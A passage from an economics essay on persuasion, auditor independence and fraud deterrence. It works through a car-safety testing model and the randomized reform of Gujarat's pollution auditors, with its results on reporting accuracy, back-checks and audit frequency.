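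Between χ = 2/3 and χ = 3/4, the firm's profit is 1 − χ, so it falls as the bank becomes more independent. Below 2/3, trust collapses and the profit returns to 1/4. The firm gains from the lower independence because a credible leader keeps some bad news vague, which a less credible leader cannot risk. The car manufacturer has no such vagueness to give up, since a fail already proves that its car is unsafe.

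If the receiver can choose the report herself, none of this is a reason to weaken an institution. A firm that could demand an accurate report from an independent bank would earn 1/2. A car regulator who could insist on an accurate test would decide correctly in a share 0.3 + 0.7χ of cases once χ exceeded 4/7. At χ = 0.8 she would be right in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent if she rejected every car.

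### When altering a report has a price

A manufacturer may be able to change any report, but at a cost, such as a bribe or the risk of exposure. In Nguyen and Tan's *Bayesian persuasion with costly messages* (2021), the sender commissions a test, sees the result privately, and then sends a message whose cost depends on both the result and the message. They give conditions under which the sender passes on everything it has learned. Their 2019 draft describes weak commitment as a communication cost that the sender needs in order to sustain the beliefs it wants, and applies the idea to test design.

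Suppose that in the car example it costs c to turn a fail into a pass, and approval is worth 1. Under the test that passes 3/7 of unsafe cars, if c is below 1, the regulator can approve only a share c of the cars that pass, or 0.6c of all cars, as with a low penalty for false labels. This share falls gradually as c falls because a lower chance of approval makes alteration less attractive. A lower chance would not deter anyone who could alter the result for free.

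The cost of fraud must also be higher to deter the manufacturer than it was when the manufacturer could swap the car before the test. A cost of 4/7 was enough to prevent a swap because an unsafe car might have passed anyway, whereas a manufacturer that waits for the result pays only when the car has failed.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a model by Min (2021) in which the sender's preferences can depend on the state. More commitment never hurts the sender in that model. In the standard cheap-talk example, where the sender wants an action slightly above the truth, even a small chance of commitment helps both sides. The car regulator, by contrast, gains nothing from an official report that goes unaltered half the time. Partial independence seems to be more valuable when the sender and receiver share some interest in accuracy.

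Outsiders may also be able to count how often each report is given without checking whether any report is true. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) analyses a sender who can change which state leads to which message but must keep the frequency of each message fixed. A manufacturer that wants every car approved gains nothing by swapping one car's pass with another's fail, so in the car example this restriction works as well as full commitment. To enforce it, the regulator would have to know what pass rate to expect.

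### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm may serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files a false report. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the readings at all.

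Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. For these plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
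- In 2010 pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that still hired their own auditors. Adding up Duflo and colleagues' estimates gives this comparison:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
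|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

If every discrepancy was a violation that the auditor reported as compliance, auditors hid about 65 per cent of violations under the old system and 14 per cent under the new one. When auditors reported a reading within the limit, it was correct about 66 per cent of the time under the old system and about 92 per cent under the new one. The old system's figure was hardly better than the 56 per cent the regulator could have assumed without any audit.

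Plants could have caused some discrepancies by falsifying the input, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. But that would not easily put nearly three-quarters of particulate readings just under the limit, and it would not explain why audits cost less than the measurements. Duflo and colleagues also expected plants to clean up for the visit more often, if anything, under the reformed system, because they could not count on a friendly report.

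Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, so the change in reporting was not simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed system. When the within-firm comparison also subtracts the back-check readings, the result points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

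Around three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, so a dirty plant could still try to hide its pollution by not filing. The reform did not significantly change the number of plants that filed no audit, and the main results were much the same after correcting for differences between plants that filed and those that did not.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give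 reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, apparently because the regulator was more likely to act on honest reports about them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

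Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the estimate of harm from pollution may not apply in this setting, and that the figure for the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### What the package cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test the reforms separately, and they expected some of them not to work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could keep the money and invent the readings. An auditor who faced back-checks but still needed plants to hire him would have reason to stay lenient.

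The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some separate evidence. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonus began. This comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed for those auditors at the same time could have caused the jump. Back-checks themselves also seem to have mattered. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

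*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* reports a laboratory experiment that separated the effects of who chooses the auditor and who pays, both of which the Gujarat reform changed together. Auditors whom a supplier both chose and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence against the supplier was bad. Auditors whom the supplier paid but did not choose were no more lenient than others. The results suggest that the lenient auditors were returning a favour, since they had not persuaded themselves that the supplier was good. This suggests that random assignment was an important part of the Gujarat reform. But an auditor whose income depends on the same clients year after year has stronger motives than gratitude, so payment may matter more outside the laboratory.

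### How often to audit

More frequent audits can make it more expensive to keep auditors honest. *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits* (Bizzotto and De Chiara, 2022) models a regulator who hires an auditor to find violations and to motivate a firm to invest in compliance, when the auditor and the firm can collude to hide what the auditor finds. More frequent audits require larger incentives for the auditor, so the cost of keeping audits honest rises faster than the number of audits. A regulator with a larger budget will therefore not always want more of them.

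They also find that tolerating collusion can encourage investment in compliance. For example, the bribe could act as a fine. Suppose a reported violation costs a firm 10, and the regulator can afford to audit either one firm in five with honest auditors or three in five with auditors who take bribes. A violator expects to lose 2 under honest audits and, if the agreed bribe is 5, 3 under corrupt ones. A firm that could comply for 2.5 would therefore do so only under the corrupt system, although the regulator would learn nothing from the reports.

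The argument holds only if auditors can extract a large bribe. With a bribe of 2, the violator would expect to lose only 1.2. In Gujarat, auditors competed for clients and sold reports for less than an honest audit would have cost, so collusion can hardly have worked as a fine.

Firms also have to believe that an audit is likely. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm does not know whether its inspector can work properly or is stuck auditing at a low rate. After long enough without an audit, every strategic firm violates the rules, even if all the inspectors who can work properly are doing their best.

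Suppose a working inspector audits in 40 per cent of months and a constrained one in 10 per cent, and the firm at first thinks each equally likely. The firm then puts the chance of an audit in the first month at 25 per cent. After six months without an audit, it puts the chance that the inspector is working at only 8 per cent, and the chance of an audit in the next month at 12 per cent. A clean audit can interrupt this decline. Gujarat's public announcement that the colleges would check 20 per cent of readings may have helped in the same way, because auditors did not have to guess the rate from experience.

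### Independence or penalties

Random assignment and central payment took away the plant's means of rewarding a lenient auditor, which in the model means a higher χ. Back-checks and the accuracy bonus gave the auditor more to lose from a false report, and so raised the bribe a plant would have to offer. The reform probably worked in both ways. The same audit firms behaved differently for different plants, so independence depended more on the terms of the job than on the auditor's character. The jump in 2010 suggests that penalties also had an effect.

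Losing the bonus cannot have been the only penalty auditors feared. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who did the work properly spent 26,000 rupees more on travel and sampling than one who did not, while falling from the top pay band to the bottom cost only 17,500. An auditor who thought only about that year's money would often have done better to invent the readings, and in 2009 there was no bonus at all. Auditors may also have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. A public record of accuracy might strengthen that fear. *Persuasion for the long run* shows that the wish to keep a good record can make a sender credible, and that coarse summaries of past accuracy can support this without making the sender worse off.

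In the car example, a regulator who prescribes an accurate test makes better decisions with each increase in χ above 4/7. If χ is lower, raising the cost of alteration does not help her until it reaches the full value of approval. Below that value, manufacturers change just enough fails to passes to make her indifferent about approving a car that passes, and she again decides correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Once the cost reaches that value, nobody alters a report and she makes no mistakes. A smaller penalty may therefore achieve little unless the auditors are also reasonably independent.

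Such a penalty also requires someone trustworthy to find the false reports. In Gujarat the colleges looked for them for two years, supervised by researchers, and had no plants of this kind as clients. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they checked.
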